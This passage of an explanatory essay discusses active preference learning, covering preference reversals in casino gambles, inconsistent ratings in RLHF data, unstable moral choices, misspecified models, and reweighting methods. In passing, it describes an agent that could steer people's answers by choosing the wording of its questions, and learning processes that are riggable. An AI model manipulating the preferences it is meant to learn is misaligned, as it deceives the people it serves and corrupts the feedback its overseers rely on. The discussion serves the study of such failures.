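However, the ordinary agent did badly here partly because the researchers had decided that the mother was right, and whoever chooses the default decides whose answer counts. The designer also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely, and the agent has to predict answers that nobody gave. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A strict version of their remedy would therefore make later mistakes in the learning rule harder to correct.

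### When the question creates the preference

The argument about average belief also assumes that the person already has a preference for the question to reveal. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) tested something close to this assumption with 44 people who gambled their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In each pair of bets, one offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. For example, one bet gave a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3, while the other gave a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Both were worth 7 chips on average.

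Players first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In 229 cases they chose the bet with the better chance of winning, but in 185 of those (81%) they put a higher price on the other bet. When they chose the bet with the large prize, they priced the other one higher only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds.

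Later experiments have reproduced this reversal many times, but some other effects of wording are less reliable. In one well-known report, people favored an option with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks more often when asked to choose an option than when asked to reject one. A replication with more than 1,000 people found no consistent effect.

The casino results give an agent the same opportunity as the child with two parents. Players favoured the bet with the better odds 47% of the time when choosing between bets, but only 14% of the time when pricing them. An agent that would benefit from selling the bets with large prizes could ask for prices. If neither answer is the true preference, no fixed fact determines which way of asking is right.

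*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstable answers in data for training language models. In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Within these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100, and a request for a plan to do much the same at 0. In another dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

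Three pairs of prompts are a small sample, and a careful reader might see a real difference between prompts the researchers considered equivalent. But the second dataset contained many large differences between ratings of nearly identical exchanges.

People who rated less consistently also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias that won't average out. But someone who rates every prompt close to 100 will look consistent on any pair, so part of the link may come from the limits of the scale. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

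They recommend repeating some questions, varying the wording and order, and giving less weight to answers that change for no good reason. An answer that changes can still be informative, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it. Designers can also misread consistent answers, because one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting.

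Raters may also choose their answers to influence what the system learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that people who believe their answers will shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgment because they want the system to learn certain norms.

### When early answers choose the later questions

In active learning, unlike in a fixed questionnaire, an unstable answer can change which questions come next. Suppose two people have the same vague preferences, but by chance one picks the cheaper of two flights and the other picks the faster one. The agent may then ask them about different trade-offs. If people build preferences out of whatever a question brings to mind, the two may end up with different preferences because of the questions they saw.

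*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) measured how stable such answers are by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. The researchers switched the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeated questions harder to recognise. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues report in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) that on some of these questions, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often when they found the choice difficult. For many participants, the weights that best explained their choices also changed from session to session.

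A rule such as uncertainty sampling may therefore concentrate on the questions people answer least consistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six comparisons over five sessions, again with a random layout. To help separate changes of mind from carelessness, it excludes any session in which the participant failed an easy check, such as a choice involving a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney.

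Keswani and colleagues then simulated people who changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some began to care about only one feature, for example, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, an agent using information gain often overtook random selection again within 10 to 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a late change, it often did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the 50 comparisons. Both methods learned from outdated answers, but the agent using information gain also chose its questions based on them.

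None of these simulated agents allowed for preferences to change. *Action*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that the standard guarantees for learning from preferences fail when preferences drift, and suggests giving older answers less weight. But this also discards useful information about people whose preferences have not changed.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Even if people have stable preferences and the agent has no reason to steer them, its choice of questions can mislead it. Suppose a household robot must learn how annoying its noise is, with loudness on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's annoyance is the square of the loudness, so it is 0.25 at a loudness of 0.5. The robot wrongly assumes a straight line:

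annoyance = w × loudness

The robot plays sounds and asks the person to rate them, and the ratings are equally noisy at every loudness. Under the robot's model, louder sounds always reveal more about w, because an error in w changes their ratings more. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks only about the loudest sound and learns that w is 1. A robot that asks about random sounds learns that w is about 0.75, which gives the best fit over the whole range.

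| Loudness | True annoyance | Prediction from chosen questions | Prediction from random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Over the whole range, the average squared error is 0.033 with chosen questions and 0.0125 with random ones. Asking more questions about the loudest sound would only make the robot more certain of the wrong predictions. But if it had assumed that annoyance was w × loudness², the same questions would have given it the right answer at every loudness.

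*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of a line fitted to a curve. It also reports simulations of people deciding whether to accept gambles. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people behaved this way, choosing questions by information gain sped up learning and caused no lasting error. When they instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, the learner made worse predictions with questions chosen by information gain than with random ones.

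Keswani and colleagues found milder effects when their simulated people used if-then rules, combined features in ways the agent's model left out, or relied on features the agent couldn't see. As the mismatch between the people and the model grew, the advantage of active learning over random selection shrank, and in some cases random selection was slightly better. The two studies' measures may explain part of the difference in results. Keswani and colleagues counted only whether the agent predicted the right choice, while Sloman and colleagues also penalised misplaced confidence.

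Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a wrong model into three parts:

total error = error of the best available model + error from not finding that model + interaction between the two

In the noise example, the best straight line has an error of 0.0125, and the choice of questions adds 0.021. The interaction between these two errors is zero there, but in more complex models they can reinforce or partly cancel each other. Tang and colleagues' rule selects questions that are informative, representative and likely to make the errors cancel. It beat both information gain and random selection in three simulated problems, including choosing when to take blood samples, but they did not test it on preferences. In two of the problems, it made the best predictions even though its questions were the least representative of any method's,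 so an unrepresentative sample is not always harmful.

Answers to the questions an agent chooses can also be hard to reuse. The robot's ratings all concern the loudest sound, so linear, quadratic and cubic functions fit them equally well. A designer who later suspects that the relationship is curved will have to ask new questions. Similarly, the pairs in the DeltaQwen dataset were excellent for fine-tuning a language model but poor for training a reward model.

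### Random questions and reweighting

A designer can look for these errors with a random audit, in which the agent asks some randomly chosen questions and keeps the answers out of its training. The noise robot predicts the answers to its own questions correctly on average, but an audit would show that it overestimates annoyance by about 0.17 across the whole range. If individual ratings typically vary by 0.2, 25 random questions would measure this gap to within about 0.09. But an audit won't detect a framing effect if its questions use the same framing.

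The agent can also train on random questions, but if half of the robot's questions are random, w falls only from 1 to 0.94, because the loudest sound still dominates the fit. To correct this, the agent can weight each answer in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. This brings w back to about 0.75, but the answers about the loudest sound then get almost no weight.

In practice, an agent rarely asks the same question twice, so its pool shrinks as it learns. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that allow for this. If the agent asks M questions from a pool of N, and the m-th question had a probability q of being its next choice, the answer gets this weight:

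weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

When an agent asks ten questions from a pool of 100, the answer to the first gets a weight of 0.11 if that question had a 50.5% chance of selection, and 1.91 if it had a 0.5% chance. With random selection, every weight is 1. The correction works fully only if every remaining question has some chance of selection, so an agent that always picks the top-scoring question has to add some randomness. The designer also has to store the weights with the answers. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the unweighted sample still differs from a random one.

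As another precaution, Sloman and colleagues suggest assuming that people's answers are noisier than they seem. In their simulations with straight lines and curves, this removed the extra error that came from choosing the questions. It worked almost entirely by making the model's predictions less confident, rather than by changing which questions the agent asked. However, the agent also learns less from each answer, which is a waste if its original model was right.

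Reweighting helped Farquhar and colleagues fit simple models such as linear regression, where every answer affects the whole fit. With neural networks, reweighting often failed to improve training and sometimes made it worse. A large network can fit a small dataset too closely, and the bias from active learning can partly counteract this. For a neural reward model, the weights may therefore be more useful for estimating its error than for training it.
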